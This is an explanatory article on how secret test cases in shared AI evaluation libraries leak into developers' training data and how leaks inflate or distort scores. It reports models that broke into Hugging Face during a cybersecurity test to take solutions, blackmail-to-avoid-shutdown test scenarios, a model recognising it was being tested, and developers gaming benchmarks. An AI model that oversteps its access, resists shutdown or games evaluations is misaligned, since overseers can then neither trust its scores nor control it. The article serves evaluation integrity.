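# Protecting Secret Test Cases in Shared AI Evaluation Libraries

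## What a shared evaluation library is and why some of its test cases are secret

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks used to test what an AI model can do or how it behaves. A shared evaluation library is a collection of these tasks that more than one organisation contributes to or uses. AI companies, universities, government institutes and independent testing groups use these libraries, sometimes to test a model before its release. Much of the content is public, but some of it has to stay secret. Keeping it secret is difficult because the company that built a model usually also runs the computers on which outsiders test it.

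### One test case, from author to score

A test case is one question, prompt or scenario together with its answer or scoring rule. Suppose a security engineer at a university writes a test case that gives the model forty lines from an invented server sign-in log. The model has to name the account that an intruder has taken over and the first line that shows it. In line 23, the account "mwright" signs in from Lisbon eleven minutes after signing in from Toronto. The answer is "mwright, line 23", and the scoring rule gives one point for both parts and no points for only one.

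The engineer's group writes 199 more such cases. All these cases, together with a metric, a rule that sums up performance in a single number, make a benchmark. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of the field, uses the term in roughly this way, though the vocabulary is unsettled. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, notes in its *Best Practice* guide (2026) that others use "benchmark" for what it calls an evaluation.

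An evaluator, the organisation that runs the test and reports the result, now sends all 200 logs to a model and compares the replies with the answers. The model gets 132 right, so the published score is 66%. Most readers want to know how the model would do on other logs like these. For this purpose, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), asks evaluators to publish a confidence interval, which is the range of scores to expect from a different set of similar questions. For 132 out of 200, the 95% interval runs from about 59% to 72%.

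A model's score on these 200 cases is not good evidence of how it would do on similar ones if the cases were in its training data. Training data is the text and other material a model learns from, which for language models includes large parts of the web. If the group posts its benchmark online and the model's developer collects the page, the next model may produce "mwright, line 23" from memory. Google DeepMind (2026) compares this to a student who has already seen the exam paper. The confidence interval would not reveal the problem, because it measures only the uncertainty that comes from choosing questions at random. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* gives a similar example of a coding benchmark with very stable scores, whose questions come from a tutorial site that was in the top models' training data. Rerunning that benchmark would confirm the rankings without correcting the mistake.

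So the group might publish 100 cases as samples and keep the other 100 as a held-out set, which evaluators use for scoring and developers do not get to see. Evaluators also make a separate split of their own, because adjusting prompts and settings on the same cases they score inflates the result. As a starting point, the International Network advises them to make adjustments on 70–80% of the cases and report results only on the remaining 20–30%. This second split does not change which cases the developer has seen. If evaluators applied it to the 100 secret cases, the reported score would be based on only 20 to 30 of them, and a score of 66% would have a margin of error of close to twenty points either way.

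### What a library contains and who uses it

Inspect Evals is an example of an open library. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, created it in 2024 with Arcadia Impact, which runs AI safety projects, and Canada's Vector Institute. The library grew from a handful of examples to more than 120 evaluations, according to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*. UK AISI's *Inspect Evals* lists tests ranging from school mathematics and Thai national exams to 40 professional-level hacking challenges and tests of whether a model will get around human oversight. An entry typically combines a dataset of cases, a procedure for giving them to a model, and a scorer. Anyone can install the library and run a test with one command.

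Some of the library's evaluations come from the companies whose models it tests. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* gives priority to evaluations from major AI labs, credible academic groups and well-known safety organisations. In a 2025 appeal for funds, Arcadia Impact listed UK AISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing group METR and the research organisation RAND as users. Arcadia Impact had reason to make the list impressive, but staff at UK AISI wrote in support under their own names, and one of them reported that CAISI had based its version of the hacking benchmark on the copy in Inspect Evals. Users run the library's tests to check that they have connected a new model properly before a testing exercise, and to understand odd results during one.

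In May 2026 the maintainers of Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new evaluations because quality control on one big collection had become unmanageable. Authors now keep new evaluations in their own repositories, and Inspect Evals lists them. A library can therefore list evaluations as well as store them, and this distinction is useful when some of the contents are secret.

### Why organisations share, and what sharing puts at risk

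The most obvious reason to share evaluations is that they take time and money to write and maintain. One coding benchmark in the UK catalogue has 100 tasks and took 500 person-hours to write. For three months of 2025, when the library held about 90 evaluations, Arcadia Impact put the cost of full staffing at £90,000. Allaire recalls in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that before there was a common library, organisations kept their own versions of the same benchmarks, which meant duplicated work, little peer review and fewer evaluations overall.

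Sharing also makes scores comparable. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) shifted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The effect is much weaker on simple tests. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and settings on a 198-question science quiz, scores ranged from 74% to 80%, which is within the noise for so few questions. A common implementation therefore matters most for tests in which the model works through a long task with tools.

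Building evaluations also takes expertise. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes using a second model to grade answers to open-ended questions against rubrics written by domain experts, with human experts' scores as a check on the grader. Government institutes can add their knowledge of national security threats. Few organisations have such experts, and *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

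One leak spoils a shared test for everybody who uses it. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten organisations each have a 2% chance per year of leaking their secret cases, and that leaks are independent. If each has its own set, the expected number of organisations that lose their test in a year is 0.2. If all ten hold copies of the same set, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, and all ten lose the test together, so the expected number is about 1.8, roughly nine times as high. Other numbers would also show an increase, as long as every user holds a copy. This is one argument for leaving the cases with a single custodian.

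A leak to one developer contaminates only that developer's models. But if an evaluator knows that test cases have leaked and doesn't know which developer has them, the evaluator can no longer trust a comparison between any two developers' models.

### Two grounds for secrecy

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives two reasons for an evaluator to keep a dataset private. One is to keep the test valid, and the other is to keep sensitive or harmful information from getting out. Both reasons can apply to the same test case, but they call for different protections.

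The sign-in log is secret only to keep the test valid, since nobody could do harm with it. It needs to be kept from the developer and from anything that feeds the developer's training data, including the public web. Knowledge about the test can make it less valid even when the cases stay hidden. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose cars carried software that detected the official emissions test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure, and then changed how the emissions controls worked. They suggest the company might not have managed this without such detailed knowledge of the procedure.

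A test case that asks how to make a pathogen spread more easily, and includes an expert's correct answer, needs to be kept from anyone who might act on it. ISED would allow carefully vetted recipients to have such data if they need it for a legitimate purpose. Everyone else would get a description of how the evaluators built and checked the dataset, perhaps with synthetic examples.

The two reasons for secrecy differ most in whether the developer should see the case. The developer is the one party that must not see a case kept secret for validity, but its safety staff may be exactly the people who should see one kept secret because it is dangerous. ISED names developers among the parties who could securely receive working methods for breaking a model's safeguards, so that they can improve the model.

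The two also differ in how long they need to stay secret. When the log benchmark is retired, it can be published in full so that outsiders can check the answers. Its cases are harmless, and they are no longer useful for scoring after that. The pathogen case may be just as useless for scoring, but it stays secret after retirement because someone could still use its answer to cause harm.

Evaluators can tolerate publishing some of the log cases, but ISED thinks they must withhold a large proportion to reduce the risk of contamination substantially, because a developer can use the published cases to generate similar training material. How large that proportion must be is an open question. For dangerous content, no proportion is safe to publish, because releasing even one case can do harm.

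UK AISI restricts access to named staff with a need to know, uses code names for companies and testing exercises, and hires people to try to break into its systems. These measures are suited to keeping dangerous content from outsiders, but they don't protect a test's validity if the institute then sends the question to the developer's servers.

Some authors avoid the danger by testing a proxy. The UK catalogue includes 3,668 public multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking. Publishing these questions exposes them to contamination, just as publishing the sign-in log would. Authors also need evidence that a proxy tracks the dangerous ability.

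### Author, trustee, evaluator, developer

Any arrangement for secret tests has four roles. The author writes the test cases. The trustee is an independent body that holds secret cases for others and decides who may use them and how. The evaluator runs the test and reports the score. The developer trains the model under test.

Real organisations combine these roles. UK AISI both writes and runs tests, and AI companies write benchmarks and report their own models' scores on them. Often there is no trustee, and the author or the evaluator keeps the file. Bucknall and colleagues raise the possibility of a neutral intermediary who can see the whole evaluation, but expect this to be politically difficult because developers would have to give up some control.

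### Closed models and secret tests

An evaluator can easily run a secret test on an open-weight model, one whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download. The evaluator copies the model onto its own machines, and the test cases stay there. A closed model stays with its developer, and outsiders send it text and receive its replies through an application programming interface (API). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this kind of access, without any view of the model's inner workings, as typical of most current third-party evaluations. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that the API delivers the questions to the developer in plain text. The evaluator can keep the answer key, but that gives little protection when the developer has staff, or a model, able to solve the questions.

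Bucknall and colleagues call the general difficulty the mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. Let P_M be what the model's owner wants to keep private and P_E what the evaluator wants to keep private. Let R_E be what the evaluator requires from the owner, and R_M what the owner requires from the evaluator. The problem exists when both overlaps contain something:

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

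The overlap P_M ∩ R_E includes the model weights, which are valuable and sensitive, and which an evaluator could use to test in private if it had a copy. The other overlap is less obvious, because a developer has no evident need to read the sign-in log. But the developer may want assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits and handling access securely, and the obvious way to get it is to watch what the evaluator sends. Hardware and cryptographic schemes for testing without revealing the test cases aim to ease this conflict by giving the developer that assurance without the content.

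Without such schemes, evaluators have mostly relied on promises. UK AISI asked companies to guarantee that they would not log its tests. Some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention", but Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether this covers external evaluations, or whether an outsider could verify it. To protect their fully private test set, the makers of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" one. They acknowledged that exposure to commercial APIs might leak the semi-private set.

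Asking for the weights has not worked either. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received an unencrypted copy of a leading closed model to protect a benchmark. Evaluators are in a poor position to insist because, as Bucknall and colleagues wrote in 2025, external testing rested on voluntary agreements, which a developer could decline without penalty if it disliked the terms.

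## How test cases reach developers and their training data

A secret test case can reach a developer by six routes. One is logging, which UK AISI tried to prevent by asking companies not to log its tests. The others are publication followed by web crawling, reworded copies in training sets, code repositories that contain the test or its source material, people with access, and theft from the computers that store the test. The routes differ in what leaks, who can stop it, and whether anyone can later find out what happened.

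### Publication and web crawling

The web text in training data comes from crawlers, programs that copy pages in bulk. A crawler copies whatever is on the page, which for many benchmarks includes the answers as well as the questions.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured how much of 20 public benchmarks four openly available models could recite. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, then wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers, none of which had been in its input. It recited 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA. The researchers counted only complete word-for-word matches, so a model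 with a count of zero may still have trained on the questions. ERNIE also gave HumanEval problems in their original order and repeated a misspelling ("examble") from the original file. This suggests that its training data included a copy of the whole file, though it doesn't show how the copy got there.

A test can partly leak even if its author never publishes the answers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, describes an early example. PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, came out after OpenAI had assembled GPT-3's training data, and its answers were kept hidden. But crowd workers had written the questions with the help of web pages, and some of those pages were in the training data, so OpenAI marked its PIQA result with an asterisk.

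### The SWE-bench Verified audit

The most detailed public account of this route is OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), an audit of a benchmark OpenAI had put together. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, uses real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that passes tests it isn't shown. The reference answer, called the "gold patch", is the fix a human programmer wrote at the time. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems, and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Anyone could read the projects, their release notes and the benchmark online.

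OpenAI first became suspicious of its own model, GPT-5.2, which had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one task from Django, a toolkit for building websites, the hidden tests required a parameter named "edit_only", which the problem report did not explicitly call for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter and a rough guess at which version of Django had introduced it.

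Such tasks were nearly impossible because their tests were faulty. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests rejected correct solutions because they required details such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. Faults like these make contamination matter more, because a model that has memorized the fix can also meet the unstated requirements.

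To search for contamination more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had each task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests, and could change its approach over 15 turns. A judge model graded how much new information about the task each reply revealed. Where the evidence looked strong, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and OpenAI's staff read the examples they later published.

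GPT-5.2 received the identifier of a Django task and part of one sentence about a login check that should not query the database when there is no username. It named the right file and function and produced the exact fix, including the handling of a missing password, which the hint did not mention.

Claude Opus 4.5 received the identifier and topic of a task from Astropy, a library for astronomers. It named the file and function, and quoted word for word a code comment and the four lines under it that the fix removed.

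Given only the identifier of another Django task, Gemini 3 Flash described the bug, which let usernames end in a line break, and wrote out the corrected rule for valid usernames with the right line numbers.

The Claude example is weaker evidence than the other two. The lines Claude quoted were in Astropy's public code before the fix, so a model could know them without having seen the fix. In the Django examples, the models did know the answer, but they could have learnt it from later versions of Django rather than from the benchmark. The source makes no difference to the score, but it matters for prevention, because removing the benchmark's own files from the training data would not remove the answers in later versions of Django.

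OpenAI concluded that all three models had seen at least some of the problems and solutions. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI did not release its labels for individual tasks, so readers cannot tell how many of the 500 tasks each model could reproduce. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The same procedure had found rarer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model had reproduced a complete gold patch.

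OpenAI withdrew that recommendation after five months, in July 2026, this time because it had found that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken. It reported that scores on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Memorisation had also become a concern. Ganhotra quotes a note in OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.5 about "evidence of memorization" on SWE-Bench Pro, and a similar footnote from Anthropic.

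Authors have the most control over this route, but only until they publish. After that, anyone can copy the page to a site the author does not run. OpenAI advises authors to password-protect the files they post, and developers to filter strictly for canary strings. A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that an author places in a test file so that developers can find and discard copies, but it is useless if someone copies the question without it. Publication leaves a good record because the page is public and often dated, but only the developer can check whether its crawler collected the page.

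### Prompts sent through the developer's interface

A developer can keep the questions that an evaluator sends to its closed model. In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) estimated how much test data researchers exposed this way in ChatGPT's first year. Of 212 papers that tested the models behind ChatGPT, 90 had used the chat website, and together they had sent about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets. Some researchers chose the website because it was free. OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on conversations from the website, but said that it did not train on what customers sent through the API. Website users could opt out of training, but Balloccu and colleagues found no sign that anyone had.

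These figures measure what OpenAI could have used, and nobody outside the company knows what it did use. They may also be too high, because Balloccu and colleagues counted a whole dataset when a paper did not report how much of it was used. Many of the datasets were already public, but a secret test may first leak when a single researcher pastes its questions into a chatbot whose developer can use them for training.

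A logged prompt can be better training material than a web page. It comes with instructions for doing the task, and in some of the papers it also included correct answers, either as worked examples or for ChatGPT to use in grading. Logged prompts are also harder to filter out. Researchers add instructions to a test question, shorten it, or reword it to see whether the model can still answer, so the result no longer matches the original file. Even a developer that tries to keep test questions out of its training data may therefore miss some in its logs.

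Both the evaluator, who chooses how to send test cases, and the developer, who decides what to keep, can help prevent test cases from entering training data. The evaluator has a record of what it sent and when, but only the developer has a record of what happened to the test cases afterward.

Coding tools can send much more than the prompt. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* describes a coding tool that copied users' entire codebases to cloud storage, including password files and the history of past changes, without asking or telling them. An evaluator who ran such a tool in a folder containing both a test and its answer key would hand over both. Deleting the key first might not help if the change history still contained it. The evaluator can avoid this by running the tool on an isolated machine that holds only what the model is meant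 to see.

### Reworded copies in training sets

A training set can contain a test case in different words. For example, someone could change the account name in the sign-in log described earlier and replace Lisbon and Toronto with Madrid and Montreal. A search for the original text would not find the new version, but training on it would still give a model practice at the same puzzle.

In July 2026 a German research consortium released Soofi S, an open language model, and later that month disclosed that it had trained the model on reworded questions from GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026), the model's technical report, explains how this happened. One of the consortium's datasets, QA-base, was supposed to contain paraphrased practice questions from 25 standard benchmarks.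 Many benchmarks label their practice questions "train" and their scoring questions "test". GPQA has only scoring questions, and on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, they carry the default label "train". The consortium's software selected questions by label, so paraphrased GPQA questions went into the training data, in English and in German translation.

The team had been tracking GPQA scores during training and saw nothing odd. The score on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the benchmark, rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4, while the score on HumanEval, which the mistake did not affect, rose by 18.3 points. QA-base made up only about 0.05% of the data mixture at that stage. Outsiders found the problem shortly after the release by reading the published dataset. Droste and colleagues then went through the rest of QA-base and found that they had made the same mistake with three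 other benchmarks (TruthfulQA, BLiMP and Inverse Scaling), though they had not reported scores on any of them. They removed GPQA from their results, recalculated the averages for all the models in their comparison, and released a corrected dataset.

When selecting data, they now check every benchmark against a list based on its original publication, and they search the final training data for runs of words that also occur in their tests. The first check addresses their mistake. The second is good at finding copies, but it could miss paraphrases and would probably miss German translations of English questions, which were what had leaked.

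In *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), members of the project told The Decoder that the incident showed the value of openness, since outsiders could find the questions only because the data was public. That seems right. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) likewise relied on an open model, Olmo 3, to search training data for reworded duplicates of test questions, and found some. When a developer keeps its training data private, outsiders can't search it for such leaks. The developer's data team is also best placed to stop them, because the author of a test has no way of knowing who is paraphrasing it.

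### Source code and test repositories

A developer can train on the material a test was built from without anyone noticing that the test depends on it. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, builds its own benchmark, CursorBench, from its engineers' work. Each task pairs an engineer's request with the code that resulted. According to Jain, in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, many of the tasks come from Cursor's private codebase, which reduces the risk that models have seen them in training.

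Cursor trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI. It disclosed in a footnote to the July 2026 announcement, *Introducing Grok 4.5*, that the training data had accidentally included an earlier snapshot of Cursor's codebase, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, though "the exact impact is unclear". Cursor left the CursorBench score out of the announcement, removed the data for future models and began a larger update of the benchmark. It has since reported a CursorBench 4.1 score for a later model, Grok 4.7.

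How much the snapshot helped would depend partly on its date. A snapshot from after an engineer's change contains the solution to the corresponding task, while one from before the change would only make the model familiar with the surrounding code. The codebase reached a training set even though web crawlers couldn't access it, because the company that owned the test was also training a model. No outsider could have stopped this, and outsiders know about it because Cursor checked and reported its findings.

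Public repositories cause similar accidents on a larger scale. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) examined leakage across 83 software engineering benchmarks. The most heavily leaked ones probably leaked because training data included GitHub problem reports, the projects that supplied the benchmarks' tests, and many collections of exercises from the programming site LeetCode. A single copied project accounted for 504 leaked samples of the benchmark BigCloneBench.

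A repository may also contain the scoring rules. In November 2026, Schaeffer and Räuker tested the model Kimi K3.1 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of computer tasks. In 23% of its attempts, the model stated rules from the hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions, which the previous version never did. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the work with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and an automatic judge found possible examples in 9 of 63 tasks, against 1 of 63 for the older model. One task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach and gave no vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, the model included all four ranges that the hidden test checks. Music textbooks give conventional ranges for choirs, so this example is weak evidence by itself. Schaeffer and Räuker found stronger evidence when they edited a task to contradict a hidden rule and the model kept following the old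 rule. They may have found traces of a leaked test file, but how it leaked is unknown.

### Staff, contractors and funders

Every secret test has authors and reviewers, and often a funder. Careful review alone creates many exposures, where an exposure is one person outside the trustee seeing one case. OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, which makes 5,097 exposures. Those problems were already public, but the same review of a secret benchmark would create as many exposures before any model took the test.

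When test cases don't come from public material, more of the risk of a leak comes from the people who have seen them. After its audit, OpenAI called for more tests that experts write privately, citing its own GDPval, in which trained reviewers also grade the answers. Web crawlers cannot collect such tasks, but the experts who write them can disclose them. A funder may also have access, as OpenAI did to much of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark it paid for.

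A reviewer can reveal what kind of training data a developer should produce without disclosing a single test case, for example by mentioning in conversation that half the questions concern sign-in logs. A file server can record who opened which file, but not what they remembered or repeated. None of the documented leaks described here came from an insider, but this is weak evidence that such leaks are rare, because a conversation leaves no record. The holder of the test can limit the damage by showing each reviewer only some of the cases. A developer can help by separating the staff who handle outside tests from those who choose training data.

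### Theft from the host

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark had broken into Hugging Face and taken solutions to the test. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*.

A thief can take everything the host stores, including answers and scoring rules that no evaluator would send to a model. If a model obtains the answers during a test, that run's score is worthless, even if the model was never trained on the stolen cases. The host is mainly responsible for preventing theft, although an author can reduce the loss by storing the answers elsewhere. Theft can leave a better record than the other routes if the host keeps detailed logs and the intruder does not erase them.

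### Accidental and deliberate leakage

The developers say the Soofi and Cursor leaks were accidents, and the circumstances are consistent with that. The Soofi team published the dataset that revealed the mistake, and Cursor withheld the score that would have benefited from the leak. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base is harder to judge, because its recitations could look the same whether a crawler picked up a copy of HumanEval or an engineer added one on purpose.

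A developer can also target a benchmark without having any of its test cases, by writing similar questions to train on or by practising the answer format. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls this "benchmaxxing" and uses "benchleaking" only where the test's own examples enter the training data. Unlike the Soofi leak, benchmaxxing is deliberate and involves no leaked test cases. Both can produce high scores that mislead readers, but keeping the cases secret prevents only leaks.

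Which protections are worth having depends partly on whether leaks are mostly accidental or mostly deliberate. Canary strings, filters and careful labels work only if the developer wants to keep test cases out of its training data. They take little effort, and correct labelling would have prevented the Soofi leak. A developer that wants to train on the questions can delete the canary string and paraphrase the rest, and it also controls the logs and training data that would reveal this. The only dependable protection against such a developer is to make sure it never gets the cases. Many developers probably would not cheat, but have little reason to search hard for a leak that raises their scores, because they benefit from high ones.

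### What contracts and no-logging promises cover

A promise not to log prompts deals with only one of the six routes. It also has to cover every tool the evaluator uses, since a coding assistant may upload test cases that the chat interface doesn't keep. A contract in which the developer agrees not to train on the test cases is broader, because it can apply however the developer obtained them.

| Route | Promise not to log prompts | Contract not to train on the cases |
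|---|---|---|
| Publication and crawling | No effect | Works if the developer can recognise the cases |
| Prompts sent through the interface | Closes the route if the developer keeps the promise | Allows logs but forbids training on them |
| Reworded copies | Helps only if the copies come from logs | Forbids deliberate rewording; accidental copies are hard to recognise |
| Source code and repositories | No effect on copies obtained elsewhere | Works if the developer knows which repositories to exclude |
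| Staff, contractors and funders | No effect | Binds the developer; other people need their own agreements |
| Theft from the host | No effect | Does not stop a thief, but forbids the developer to train on what was taken |

The contract is difficult to carry out because a developer cannot search its training data for questions it has never seen. If the author gives the developer the questions to filter out, this creates the exposure that the contract was meant to make harmless. The author can instead share a canary string and keep the questions secret, but the string is lost when someone paraphrases or retypes the test. A contract also binds only those who sign it, so it places no duty on a website that reposts the test or on another developer that crawls the website.

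An evaluator who suspects a breach would again need to see the developer's logs or training data, so few contracts would be much use without a right to inspect them. Even with that right, a contract deals better with deliberate breaches than accidental ones. Neither the Soofi team nor Cursor meant to train on test material, so a promise not to do so would have made no difference unless it also made them check for it.

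## How much leaked cases change scores, and how a leak is detected

The effect of a leak on a score depends on how many cases leaked and how much better the model does on them. Let c be the share of test cases that leaked, p the model's success rate on cases it has not seen, and m its success rate on the leaked ones. Then

observed score = (1 − c)p + cm

Suppose 20% of the cases leaked, and a model solves 50% of unseen cases and 95% of leaked ones. Its observed score is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 95% = 59%, nine points too high. The inflation equals c(m − p), where c is the share of cases leaked, m is the model's solve rate on leaked cases, and p is its solve rate on unseen ones. For the same c and m, weaker models gain more. A model that solves 90% of unseen cases would gain only one point from the same leak. If only one developer has the leaked cases, the ranking can change too, since its model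 with a true rate of 50% would beat a clean model with a true rate of 55%.

The formula assumes that the leaked cases are as hard as the rest and that training on them does not help with the others. The second assumption is often false. The value of m also varies with the model, how often the cases appear in the training data, and the stage of training.

### How much exposure it takes

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small language models from scratch on web text mixed with copies of the test questions and solutions from MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. They varied the number of copies from 0 to 3,162 and the size of the models from 34 million to 344 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For each model size, they kept the total amount of text the same, so copies of the test replaced web text.

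With up to 10 copies, scores stayed near those of clean models. At around 100 copies, they rose sharply to the maximum. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies. The clean models solved almost none of the problems, so p was close to zero and almost all of the contaminated models' score came from memory. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed their numbers, the contaminated models also scored about zero.

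The copies affected the models' predictions well before they affected the scores. Schaeffer and colleagues measured how well each model predicted the text of the reference solutions, using a quantity called the loss, which is lower for better predictions. For each number of copies R they fitted the curve

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R))

where C is the computing power used in training and E(R) is a floor that more computing power would not get below. Almost every model trained on even one copy had a lower loss than the floor for clean data, which they estimated at 3.594. With 316 copies the floor itself fell to about 0.035. The estimated floors are extrapolations from very small models, but the experiment does show that a leak too small to raise a score can still leave a trace.

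The effect of 100 copies on a large commercial model is hard to predict. The MATH test has about 1.4 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and the largest model in the experiment trained on about 6.9 billion, so 100 copies made up 2% of its training data. In a training set of 10 trillion tokens, 2% would be more than 140,000 copies, which nobody is likely to include by accident. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that training for longer on fresh text diluted the effect. But larger models memorise more from each copy, so neither the same number of copies nor the same percentage would necessarily have the same effect on them.

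Leaks into fine-tuning, the shorter training after the main stage, seem to need far less text to affect scores. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) fine-tuned four open models on the published wording of a hundred arithmetic questions, with four random seeds for each model. Accuracy on the leaked questions rose by an average of 25 points relative to questions left out of the fine-tuning. If the gain in the example above were 25 points instead of 45, the leak would add five points to the score rather than nine.

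Fine-tuning can also raise p, the success rate on cases that did not leak. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* reports that training the open model Olmo 3 on copies of half of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles such as murder mysteries, raised its score by about 20 points on both halves. In another experiment, the training data included reworded duplicates at the paper's estimate of their rate in real training data, four items in 10,000. Scores on MuSR questions with no duplicate in the data still rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on related benchmarks mostly did not improve, so the models seem to have learned how to answer this benchmark's questions rather than how to reason better. The evidence for this is weaker for MuSR, because Olmo 3 scored near chance on the related test and may have been unable to show any improvement there.

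### What replications found in real models

Outsiders usually cannot control what a developer's model trains on, but they can write a new test that resembles an old one and compare the scores. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues did this for GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems from 2021. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, and matched them to the originals by number of steps and size of answer.

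The new problems were also checked against GSM8K in three ways. Nineteen people tried to pick the new problem out of a set of five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Fourteen others, working under a time limit, solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones. Two models trained only on data from before 2021, which predates GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets.

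Models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. An earlier version of the paper gave the largest drop as 13 points, and *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) still cites that figure. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families showed a drop, while the leading models of the time showed little or none. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the view that strong models can solve such problems whether or not they have seen them. In the formula, p for these models is already close to m. They point out that Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

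Memorised questions explained only part of the drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, yet it assigned the text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training may have passed on information about the correct reasoning steps but not the questions themselves. The Llemma models, whose public training data did contain a few GSM8K problems, showed almost no drop.

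A more recent comparison found no gap. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, has a public part and a private part. Across 47 model configurations, ability estimates from the two parts correlated at about 0.97, and no model did conspicuously better on the public part. This is good evidence that memorised questions were not distorting that ranking. It is weaker evidence about older benchmarks, whose questions have had more time to spread.

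### When a leak makes a model look safer

Leaked questions usually make a model look more able than it is. In safety tests, they can make it look safer than it is. The formula still applies if p and m stand for rates of bad behaviour, but m is now lower than p. Suppose a model misbehaves in 22% of unfamiliar scenarios and in 3% of scenarios like those it trained on. If half of a test's scenarios are familiar, the observed rate is 12.5% rather than 22%.

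*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that used fictional scenarios in which a model could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. After Claude Sonnet 4 was trained on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios, its rate of misbehaviour fell from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the examples also gave ethical reasons for the good behaviour. However, training on scenarios like the test's did not improve results on a separate set of automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it can "reduce our ability to detect misalignment" without making the model much safer.

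A low score can also reflect a real improvement. The same researchers trained the model on conversations in which it advised users about their own ethical dilemmas. These conversations looked quite unlike the test, but they lowered the misbehaviour rate just as far with much less data, and the model also did better on the wider audit. An outsider could not have worked out from the score alone which kind of training the company had used.

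Anthropic used the scenario-based training in the released models Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never attempted blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic left the full results for Haiku 4.5 out of its system card, the report that accompanies a model's release. According to a passage quoted by the AI blogger Simon Willison, this was because the model often said that it was being tested, and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to be representative. Training on similar scenarios may have made the test easier to recognise, though the passage does not establish this.

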